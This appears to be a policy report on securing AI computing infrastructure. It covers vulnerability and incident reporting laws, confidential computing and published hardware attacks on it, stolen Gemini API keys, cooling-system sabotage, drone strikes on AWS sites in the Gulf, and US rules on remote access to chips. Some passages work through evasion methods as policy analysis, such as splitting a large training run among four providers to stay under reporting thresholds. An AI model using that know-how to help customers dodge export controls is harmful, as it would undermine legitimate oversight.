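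Full disclosure would add to the load on the main US database of vulnerabilities, which already had 339,010 entries and a growing backlog after submissions rose by 32 percent in 2024. A provider that searched hard for its own mistakes and published them all might also look worse than a careless one if reports only counted flaws. Reports would also need to show how serious each flaw was, how long it had lasted and whether anyone had used it. The Atlantic Council wants the White House's national cyber director to lead a shared collection of this information, giving priority to weaknesses that several large providers have in common.

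In early 2025, the administration dissolved the board that made the original recommendation. The Atlantic Council has asked Congress to restore it with enough staff and the power to demand evidence, both of which would help when a provider is reluctant to share information.

### Reporting incidents and sharing warnings

US law may soon require some companies to report attacks, as distinct from flaws. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022 and left CISA to write the detailed rule. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. Many commenters asked for a narrower, less burdensome rule that was closer to existing federal requirements. The final rule reached the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While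 CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

Once the rule takes effect, covered organisations will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Until then, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA. How much the reports reveal about stolen training data will depend on whether the rule covers AI developers and their suppliers. Most of the information will go to the government, so customers choosing a provider may learn little from it directly.

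A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (which has the same initials as the agency), encourages companies to warn each other about attacks. It protects them from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share signs of an attack with the government or other firms. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) stresses that the sharing is voluntary. In a case like LiteLLM's, a quick warning from one firm could prompt thousands of others to replace stolen passwords before anyone uses them.

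The law lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for a few months at a time. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew it through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The Atlantic Council argues that even short gaps disrupt established cooperation, because companies that share information need to know the protection will last.

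### How confidential computing works

Reports and warnings help mainly after something has gone wrong. Confidential computing is meant to protect data even from a hostile cloud provider or an intruder on its servers. Unlike ordinary encryption, it protects data while the chips are processing it, using processor features that the server's operator cannot switch off unnoticed.

Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on patient records using rented GPUs. The process runs as follows:

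1. **Encrypted upload.** The hospital encrypts the records on its own computers and uploads them. It keeps the decryption key in a separate key service that it controls, so the provider stores only unreadable files.
2. **Attestation.** The provider starts a protected virtual machine. The processor calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The GPU produces a similar report on its own built-in software and security settings.
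3. **Release of the key.** The hospital's key service checks both signatures and compares the hashes with those of the software that the hospital approved. It also checks that the reports contain a random number it has just sent, which stops anyone from passing off an old report as new. If everything matches, it sends the key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected machine.
4. **Processing.** Software inside that machine decrypts the records. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to memory, so other programs on the server, including the provider's own management software, see only scrambled data. Traffic between the processor and the GPU is encrypted as well.
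5. **Encrypted output.** The protected machine encrypts the trained weights, and any copies it saves along the way, before they leave it. The hospital decrypts them at home.

Attestation matters most here, because without it the hospital would have to trust the provider's claim that the protection was on. But it proves only which software is running. Hospital staff still have to decide whether to trust that software with the key, and they must approve new hashes after every update.

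### Slowdowns and prices

The slowdown from confidential computing depends heavily on the job. Zhu and colleagues at Phala Network, a company that sells confidential computing, measured it on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs in 2024. When the GPUs used a trained language model to answer users' requests, confidential computing slowed them by less than 7 percent in most cases, and hardly at all for large models and long texts. Most of the delay came from encrypting data moving between the main processor and the GPU, while calculation inside the GPU ran at almost full speed. At an unchanged hourly price, a 7 percent loss of speed makes the same work about 7.5 percent more expensive.

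Training on several chips can be far slower in confidential mode, because the GPUs must encrypt and check every message they exchange to combine their results after each step. Lee and colleagues, in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), found that with four protected GPUs each training step took eight times as long on average, and almost 42 times as long in the worst case. Few developers would accept that for a large run. NVIDIA built encryption into the links between chips in its next generation, Blackwell, and says the protected chips run at nearly the same speed as unprotected ones. A buyer would want to test that claim on a training job of realistic size.

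Providers may also charge more for confidential computing. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) warns that the premium can make it unaffordable in some foreign markets, and proposes that federal export financing cover part of the difference. In April 2026, at least two American providers already offered it in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa. CNAS also advises against using it for everything. A startup that follows this advice might use it only for training runs on licensed or personal data, and process public web text on ordinary machines.

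### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, several academic teams broke the protection with cheap equipment. They placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory, where it could observe or redirect the encrypted traffic. The device used in the Battering RAM attack cost about $50. Another team's attack, TEE.fail, cost less than $1,000 and worked with newer memory. It recovered secret keys, including one that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. Anyone holding such a key can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and the customer's key service will then release the data key to it.

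Intel and AMD replied that their products do not claim to withstand an attacker with physical access to the server. That is consistent with their documentation, but the guarantee is weaker than "even the cloud provider cannot see your data" suggests, because the provider's own technicians have physical access. The security services of the country where the data centre stands might have it too, which matters for the foreign governments that CNAS hopes to reassure. The limitation is less worrying for a customer who trusts the provider's guards and is mainly concerned about hackers.

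In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German information-security centre, published an attack that did not require physical access to the machine. Someone in control of a server could use StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors, to interfere with a protected virtual machine. The protection is meant to prevent such attacks, and AMD issued fixes. These help customers only if the cloud provider installs them. A good attestation check can verify this because the attestation report includes the version of the processor's built-in software.

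### Which leaks it would stop

Confidential computing helps most when the isolation between customers fails. An intruder who escapes from a container onto the server may be able to shut down other customers' protected machines, but cannot easily read their memory because it is encrypted. This encryption does not protect containers within the same machine from each other, so each customer needs a separate protected machine.

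Encrypting files before upload and keeping the key elsewhere makes storage left open by mistake less dangerous. The encryption that cloud providers usually apply to stored files would not have helped Microsoft, because the service decrypts files automatically for anyone with a valid link. Even carefully encrypting a dataset does not protect the backups and chat logs that people forget to include. A developer can encrypt files before uploading them without paying for confidential computing, and this is probably the better place for a small team to start.

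A thief who has stolen only the password to the storage gets unreadable files, but one who can log in to the key service as an administrator can add their own software to the approved list and obtain the key in the normal way. The staff who manage the key service therefore need the strictest controls, such as a second person's approval for every change.

Suppliers remain the largest gap. The customer's secure server does not protect data that a contractor holds in readable form on its own systems. It is also hard for a secure server to stop malicious code inside an approved program. If a developer had included the October version of LiteLLM in its protected software and approved the resulting hash, attestation would have confirmed that the approved software was running, and the key service would have released the data to it. Poisoned examples would also get through. Defending against such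 code means checking each component before approving it and letting the protected machine send data only to a short list of known addresses.

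## Hijacking, sabotage and physical attack on computing power

Confidential computing can stop an intruder from reading data on a rented server, but it cannot keep the server running or stop a thief with stolen credentials from starting their own jobs. Lost computing time is also harder to replace than lost data, because a developer can restore a dataset from a copy but cannot recover an hour on scarce chips that somebody else has used or a power cut has interrupted.

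### Running up someone else's bill

Hijacking often starts with a stolen API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request so that the cloud provider knows which account to charge. A thief can use the key to run AI models or, if its permissions allow, to rent whole servers, and can resell the access.

Intruders can also get in through cluster software, which distributes jobs among many servers. If a team leaves the software's control page open to the internet without a password, an intruder can submit jobs just as the staff do. If the team already pays for those servers around the clock, its bill may not change, and the only sign may be that its own work runs slowly.

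On 11 and 12 February 2026, a thief used the Google Cloud key of a three-person software firm in Mexico to run $82,314 worth of requests on Google's Gemini models. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* takes the figures from a developer's post on Reddit. The firm normally spent about $180 a month, so the charges equalled about 38 years of ordinary bills. In early March the firm was still asking Google for relief and had received none, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). The developer complained that Google had no basic safeguard against such spikes. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* suggests that Google may be relying on contract terms that make customers responsible for protecting their keys.

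Customers do not always know that a key needs protecting. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a victim's post on Google's developer forum, describes a $14,000 bill at a small family tyre shop in Brazil. The key was for Google Maps, and Google had long told customers in its documentation to put such keys in the public code of their websites. Once Gemini became available on the same project, the key worked for Gemini too.

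A small firm may not notice the misuse until the bill arrives, because its own product keeps working. Cloud services expand automatically to meet demand, and a three-person firm has nobody watching the account overnight. Another victim, who runs a small app for video makers, discovered the misuse through a $2,200 charge. Usage records in the victim's post, *[Urgent] ~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*, showed about 100,000 successful requests in a single day, after a month with almost none, and about 1.25 million failed ones.

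An automatic alert would catch a jump like that, but somebody has to read it. A hard spending limit works without anyone having to respond, but it can also cut off a business on its busiest day. A sensible default might be a limit at several times the customer's usual spending, which the customer can raise. These measures would not affect customers who rent chips lawfully for hostile ends, since they pay their own bills.

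### Sabotage through the building

An attacker can stop a data centre without touching its servers. AI chips give off a lot of heat, and small industrial computers called controllers run the pumps and chillers that carry it away. If an intruder changes a temperature setting or stops a pump, the room warms until alarms sound and the servers shut themselves down to avoid damage. *An Invisible Attack Surface*, research by the security vendor TrendAI, describes this sequence and adds that power fluctuations can corrupt data. An interrupted training run would have to wait until the cooling worked again, then restart from its last saved copy of the weights.

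The law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) gives an example of such tampering from a different industry. In October 2026, attackers got into the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperatures, forcing stores to throw away stock. Data centres probably guard their chillers better than supermarkets do, but controllers are often easy to reach. According to the training organisation SANS, the security firm Forescout reported in August 2026, after attacks on US water systems, that more than 4,400 Rockwell Automation controllers worldwide were exposed to the internet. TrendAI also found thousands of exposed control systems near data centres, though these may belong to somebody else.

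WilmerHale also relays a warning from US agencies about "pre-positioning", in which hackers break into a network and wait, so they can disrupt it in a later crisis. CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued a detailed warning about such activity by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, in February 2024. Their advisory, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre republished as *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, reports intrusions mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. WaterISAC's *PRC-sponsored Volt Typhoon Activity and Supplemental Living Off the Land Guidance*, a summary for water companies, says such access could let the hackers manipulate the air conditioning in server rooms.

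The agencies were describing what the hackers could do with their access. They did not list data centres among the main victims, but every data centre needs electricity, and many need water. Some of Volt Typhoon's victims were small organisations with limited cybersecurity, so a well-defended data centre may depend on a poorly defended local utility. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told a House subcommittee that the most acute threat was infiltration of networks and the industrial processes they control.

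Divided responsibility inside the company can be a weakness too. Data Center Post's *Closing the Cyber-Physical Gap in Data Center Security* points out that facilities staff usually run the power, cooling and building controls, while a separate security team looks after the servers. Each may assume the other is checking the controllers for intruders.

### Parts from abroad

Some of this equipment could arrive already compromised. In *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the think tank New America, Lee (2025) writes that Chinese companies make most of the transformer substations used in AI data centres and could build in backdoors. Lee's example of an actual hardware attack, Chinese tampering with Supermicro servers, rests on a 2018 Bloomberg report that Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied.

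A part that is safe on delivery can also become dangerous later, because manufacturers often keep a remote connection for maintenance and software updates. WilmerHale therefore advises developers to find out where power, cooling, control and network equipment is designed, made and programmed, who updates and services it, and who ultimately owns each supplier. It is best to ask before buying, because replacing a substation in a working data centre means switching part of it off.

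### Testing New America's six layers

Lee divides data-centre security into six layers and wants technical measures, company policies and government action for each.

| Layer | Examples of what Lee places there |
|---|---|
| Hardware and compute | Flawed chips; attacks that infer secrets from a chip's power use or sound |
| Network and storage | Floods of traffic that overload a service |
| Model and data | Poisoning, ransomware, theft of weights |
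| Software and application | Faulty code from outside suppliers |
| Physical access | Insiders and intruders on the site |
| Geopolitical | State-backed attackers; sites in risky countries |

The scheme works fairly well for theft, which is Lee's main concern. A thief might take a model's weights from a chip's memory, from storage or through a dishonest employee, and these routes need different defences.

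The division into layers works less well for attacks that stop or hijack the computing. Lee names power and cooling as two of a data centre's five main components, but neither has a layer. A hacked chiller could be classed under software, because a program controls it, or under hardware, although the chips are undamaged. A manager who assigned one team to each layer might find that nobody was responsible for the chillers. The stolen Gemini key has no obvious place either, since the software worked as designed and the failure was in managing an account.

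The geopolitical layer overlaps with all the others because it describes who attacks and where the site is. A drone strike belongs in the geopolitical layer and perhaps also in the physical access layer, though the attacker never enters the building. Lee accepts that one asset may need protection at several layers, but an operator would do better to add layers for building systems and accounts, and to consider geopolitics at every layer.

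### The strikes in the Gulf

Jensen's 2023 warning that data centres would become military targets came true on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates in retaliation for a US-Israeli military campaign. Another drone damaged an AWS facility in Bahrain when it struck nearby. The strikes damaged structures and cut off power, and water from fire suppression caused further damage. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

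AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one. Customers who spread their work over several zones expect it to keep running if any one zone fails. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage exceeded what even multi-zone services were designed to withstand.

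At the end of April, AWS said restoration would take several months. On 15 September, when the Bahrain region had been offline for about five months, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in that region or only in one of the three UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that work was continuing on the other two UAE zones. Bahrain had no return date, and the next update on it was due in early 2027.

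Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS did not say how many had permanently lost data. The strikes hit general cloud regions, so they do not show how long it would take to replace a large cluster of AI chips. But repairing a specialised building full of scarce chips is unlikely to be quicker.

### Whether to build frontier data centres abroad

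In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026), published five months after the strikes, is about how the United States should decide such cases. It opens a nine-month research project with funding from Google's charitable arm, and it mostly sets out questions.

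Supporters of building AI data centres abroad point first to electricity. The largest centres need gigawatts of it, and connecting one to the US grid can take years. Permits, a shortage of skilled builders and local opposition cause further delay. Some other countries offer plentiful energy, quick permits and subsidies, and the Gulf states can invest their own money. Models also respond faster to foreign users when the data centre is nearby. However, Brookings notes that the United States already supplies new sites with power faster than most countries, which weakens the argument that building abroad is quicker.

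Others stress markets and alliances. The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created in July 2025, promotes packages that combine data centres, chips and models. The Institute for Progress, in *America's AI Exports Program*, recommends including cloud services that American companies run overseas, which it considers more secure than selling the hardware alone and more likely to keep customers. CNAS (2025) supported secure data centres in the Gulf, with safeguards to stop the host countries from overtaking the US in computing power. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue for building data centres in allied democracies. They put the biggest US technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion this year, so these companies are already deciding where much of the world's computing power will be.

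Brookings identifies four kinds of risk:

- **Theft and sabotage.** One building may hold chips, training data and weights that foreign spies want.
- **Foreign law.** The host government may be able to compel a company to hand over data or change how it operates.
- **Dependency.** A host could use the data centres as leverage in a dispute, because moving them would be slow and expensive.
- **Physical attack.** No agreement with the host can guarantee that a missile or drone will not get through.

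Brookings concludes that the useful question is which kinds of work can go in which countries, and on what conditions. Training can happen almost anywhere, so doing it near foreign users brings little benefit, while losing a large training cluster could set a developer back for a long time. A data centre that runs models for users benefits more from being close to them. If a drone destroys it, the developer still has copies of the model elsewhere, but theft remains a serious risk because the weights have to be on the site.

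Keeping data centres in the United States does not remove the danger of concentrating them in a few places. The commentary site Defense.info argues that the weakness exposed in the Gulf is even more concentrated a few miles from the Pentagon. Lee reports that in April 2024 about half of the more than 2,500 US data centres were in Northern Virginia, Northern California and Dallas. Virginia would be much harder for an enemy to hit with drones than Bahrain, but accidents and sabotage can happen anywhere. In 2021, faulty network equipment shut down AWS services in its Northern Virginia region for five hours and cost the company $34 million in revenue.

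The strikes have not stopped construction in the Gulf. AWS said in August 2026 that its first Saudi cloud region was on track to open in December, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

### What protection costs, and who pays

| Remedy | Main cost | Who pays first | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups in another region | Storage and copying | Customer | Work stops until the customer finds new chips |
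| Spare servers in another region | Up to a second rental bill | Customer | The same stolen key may open both |
| Hardened site | Construction, drone jamming, air defence | Operator and host government | Attacks on the power supply; large drone swarms |
| Supplier screening | Staff time, dearer or slower equipment | Operator | Unknown flaws in approved equipment |

Backups are the best value for most customers, and the Gulf strikes are good evidence for keeping them. Storing a copy of a model's weights in another region costs little compared with retraining the model, but keeping spare chips is expensive. A firm that spends $1 million a year on rented GPUs could pay nearly $2 million if it also kept an idle duplicate ready. Few startups can afford that, and those that rely on finding chips after a disaster will compete with every other customer from the same region. Laws that require data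 to stay in the country may also forbid keeping the backup abroad.

Hardening a data centre protects every customer in it, so the operator pays and can spread the cost over them all. Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground facilities, jamming and air defence, and calls them costly without giving figures. These measures may still fail against a long campaign of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres. Air defence is a job for governments, perhaps including some besides the host's. Brookings warns that if training clusters became concentrated abroad, the United States could take on new commitments to defend them. American taxpayers would then help pay to protect privately owned data centres.

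Supplier screening is probably the cheapest of these measures if an operator does it before construction, though excluding Chinese manufacturers could mean waiting longer for transformers. Governments can also require it. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reports that late amendments to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers to critical infrastructure. The US Commerce Department drafted limits on Chinese equipment in data centres but shelved them in early 2026, according to the national-security site Lawfare. The department has general powers over technology supply chains, but as of June it had issued no final rule specifically for data centres, according to *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (PYMNTS, 2026).

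Large companies can also absorb losses that would ruin small ones. *Drone Strikes Force AWS to Absorb $150M Loss, Insurance Excludes War Damages*, a market-news item, reports that Amazon's credits to Gulf customers came to about $150 million and that its insurance does not cover war. Haranas gives AWS's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as $42.2 billion, so the credits equaled roughly eight hours of sales. Rebuilding will cost Amazon more than the credits. But the Mexican firm's stolen key cost it the equivalent of decades of normal spending, and a spending limit could have prevented most of that loss for almost nothing.

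## Rules on who may rent computing power

Until November 2026, US export controls governed where advanced chips went and which companies received them, but not who used them over the internet. This created the remote-access loophole that Feith described to Congress.

### How renting escaped the export controls

The gap goes back to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decided that supplying computing power over a network did not count as an export. It confirmed this view in 2014. As a result, data centres could offer remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a licence, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

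Later rules on chip sales widened the gap between buying chips and renting them. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the office receiving them is elsewhere. Commerce repeated this in guidance in May 2026, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* summarises. So a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore could not freely buy the chips, but it could rent them from a Singaporean company.

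Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Huang also called remote access a feature of the previous policy, not a loophole. Remote use does differ in at least one way, because a cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses and can cut off access. But cutting off access does not recover a model the customer has already trained and downloaded.

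### Attempts to close the gap

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. It directed the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the order itself placed no duty on providers. The concern at the time was that foreign hackers could rent American servers, use them briefly and disappear.

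Commerce proposed a know-your-customer rule in January 2024. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had by then added a second purpose, so the proposal would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. One of the order's interim tests for a large model was 10^26 operations (such as additions and multiplications) during training. The two purposes call for different rules. A hacker may need only one server, so identity checks have to cover even tiny accounts, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and very few customers do it.

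Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the reporting duty. Commerce has apparently never finalized the 2024 proposal. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would serve little purpose if providers already had to report.

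The Biden administration had also tried to control the worldwide supply of chips through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025 and usually called the diffusion rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easy terms for close allies and limits for most other countries. Those limits would have restricted renting indirectly, since a country with few advanced chips has few to rent out. The rule also added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

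The diffusion rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime, as the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* describes. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule. Commerce promised a replacement "in the future". The formal withdrawal took another 18 months.

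The Remote Access Security Act is the most direct of these measures. It would let Commerce control remote access to chips, so that renting one to certain foreign customers could require a licence, just as shipping one does. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it does not seem to have become law. When Commerce acted in November, it regulated chip exports, which suggests that it still lacked the power to control remote access.

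### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on 19 November but may change after public comment. It requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Renting out computing power still does not count as an export.

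Officials decide each application individually. A data centre that takes on such a customer after its chips arrive also needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers when Commerce published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. The threshold is therefore:

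12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and work as a unit.

The rule still does not cover data centres in the United States, because it applies to chips that have gone to foreign data centres. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that US data centres supply about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, probably accounts for most of that. The group estimates that by the end of 2026 ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips in the United States, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Some of these chips may serve TikTok's US business, in which ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent, rather than a Chinese AI lab.

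One argument for letting Chinese companies continue renting computing power in the United States is that pushing the remaining customers abroad could make them harder to monitor. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suggests that Chinese companies mostly rent in third countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home. But keeping customers in the United States helps only if someone is monitoring them, and the identity checks proposed for American providers in 2024 are not in force.

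The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. The chips that run these systems can also train language models, so a data centre that relies on the exemption needs a way to tell what its customer is doing. This is difficult if the customer uses confidential computing to hide its work from the provider.

For certain less advanced chips sold to China, the Commerce Department relies on the buyer to check who uses them. Conditions in the Federal Register require the company that receives the chips to use "rigorous Know Your Customer" procedures to stop unauthorised parties from using them remotely. American officials therefore depend on a company in China to turn away, for example, a laboratory working for the Chinese military.

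| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Tells Commerce to write an identity-check rule | Places no duty on providers by itself |
| Know-your-customer proposal (2024) | Identity checks by US cloud providers; reports of large training runs | Apparently never made final |
| Diffusion rule (2025) | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips | Never enforced; formally withdrawn in November 2026 |
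| Remote Access Security Act | Lets Commerce license remote access directly | Passed the House; apparently not law |
| Cloud Security Act (2026) | Lets providers report suspected misuse | Introduced in June |
| Remote-access rule (2026) | Licences for chips in overseas data centres that serve certain foreign customers | In force; comments close on 19 January 2027 |

More rules may follow. In late November, many Republican senators signalled that they would join Democrats in tightening chip controls, possibly with enough votes to override a veto, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said China obtains advanced chips through both smuggling and remote access.

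### Checking a customer

The 2024 proposal is still a useful guide to what a full check would involve. Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks to rent 8,000 chips from an American cloud provider for 90 days.

1. The provider establishes who is asking. It collects the company's name, address, place of registration, contact details, source of payment and the internet addresses from which its staff will log in. It then compares these with company registers and other independent records.
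2. It looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Under the proposal, these were people with at least 25 percent of it or with substantial control over it. Suppose a founder in Beijing owns half of a laboratory, which owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns all of the Singapore firm. Multiplying the stakes gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 30 percent, so the founder counts. If the laboratory held only 45 percent of the holding company, the founder's share would be 22.5 percent, and the provider would have to fall back on the vaguer test of control.
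3. It estimates the size of the training run. The number of chips and hours on the contract gives an upper limit, so the provider does not have to read the customer's code or data. If the run could exceed the threshold, the provider reports it to Commerce.
4. It decides whether to go ahead. A provider that cannot establish who the customer is should refuse the account, or close it if it is already open. An honest answer of "Beijing" would not in itself have barred the customer under the 2024 proposal, which was mainly about identifying and reporting people. Commerce would have had to impose a separate restriction.

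The November rule adds a licence requirement at the fourth step for overseas data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries, so a stake below 25 percent is not automatically safe.

Checking customers only at sign-up is not enough, because they can later change owners or ask for more chips. Companies that sell training data face similar questions. None of these checks stops a thief who uses a key stolen from an approved customer.

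### One training run, four providers

A run of 10^26 operations shows how a customer could get around such a system. Assume that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but spends only 40 percent of its capacity on useful work, because it often waits for data or for other chips. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. The customer then needs:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000 chips.

If one provider supplies all 32,000 chips, the training run reaches the threshold and the provider reports it. If the customer divides the work evenly among four providers, each supplies about 8,000 chips and performs 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold, so none of them has to report the run. The customer could also rent 32,000 chips from the four providers in turn, for about 22 days each, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider would again handle only a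 quarter of the run.

When a training run is split between distant data centres, the chips exchange results more slowly than they would inside one building. Moving the run from one provider to the next avoids that delay but requires negotiating four large contracts for scarce chips. A developer with no other way to get the computing power might accept either drawback.

Regulators could lower the reporting threshold and have a central office add up the reports. If the threshold were 10^25 operations, all four providers would have to report. The office would still need good ownership records to recognise that four companies with different names were one customer. A lower threshold would also require collecting information on many more customers who are doing nothing wrong.

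The November rule handles this example better, at least in overseas data centres, because it limits the computing power a customer can use at one time rather than the size of the finished run. Each share of 8,000 chips is more than ten times the 750-chip limit. A Chinese developer who stayed just below the limit at a single data centre would need over ten years to complete the run, and finishing in 90 days without a licence would take at least 43 separate data centres. It is unclear whether data centres with different owners would count as "linked" if a customer connected them for one run. Morrison Foerster lists how the rule adds up computing power among the main issues for companies to raise in their comments.

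### Shell companies

Most other ways around these rules depend on hiding the customer's identity. Brackett warns that policies based only on a company's identity or nationality encourage the use of proxy companies and complicated legal arrangements. The distillation campaigns against Anthropic used fraudulent accounts, which is a reason to take this warning seriously.

However, those accounts bought answers from a finished model, which anyone can do in small amounts. Few customers want 8,000 scarce chips for three months, and a provider will normally negotiate such a contract in person. It can take weeks to check a company with no employees or history before signing. More established intermediaries are harder to screen. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, is suspected of diverting at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, Rogelberg reports. A company that already buys and runs chips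 on that scale would not look like an empty shell.

The November rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft estimate, expects smuggling networks to move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe in response. Commerce is threatening to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

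### Privacy and cost

Identity checks require cloud providers to keep passports, payment details and ownership records that they might not otherwise collect. Intruders can steal these, as the Mercor breach showed. Reporting a training run may also reveal a company's plans to officials before its competitors know of them. Limiting the checks to very large rentals would spare almost all customers, but it would also let through the small-scale hackers whom the 2021 order was meant to catch. This is a good reason to write separate rules for hacking and for large training runs.

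Size limits also matter for small providers, because much of the cost of setting up checks is the same however many customers a firm has. A rule covering every account would therefore favour the largest clouds. As a hypothetical example, suppose that identity software and a specialist to run it cost $300,000 a year. That is 3 percent of revenue for a provider with $10 million in sales. A provider with $100 billion in sales could spend a hundred times as much and use only 0.03 percent of its revenue.

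A provider with fewer than 750 chips of the kind in the example cannot exceed the November limit by itself, so it has little to check unless its data centres are linked to others. The rule burdens medium-sized firms more. These firms, such as the newer AI clouds, have enough chips to serve a large customer but lack a compliance department like Amazon's or Microsoft's.

### Losing customers to foreign clouds

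The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Rogelberg, forecasts that Chinese companies' spending on computing power in US data centres will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. American providers would lose at least some of that business if the rules covered data centres in the US. Huang has argued more generally that keeping Nvidia out of China would give the market to Chinese products that can now do much of what Nvidia's chips do. The satellite industry has made a similar complaint about earlier export controls.

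How much business would move abroad depends on the kind of rule. The 2024 proposal would have covered American providers and foreign firms that resell their services. A law-abiding customer in Brazil could have chosen a European cloud to avoid the paperwork. The November rule applies to the chip itself, even inside a foreign-made server. A Chinese developer turned away by an American company in Malaysia therefore cannot get the same chips from a Malaysian rival unless that rival has a licence or breaks the rule.

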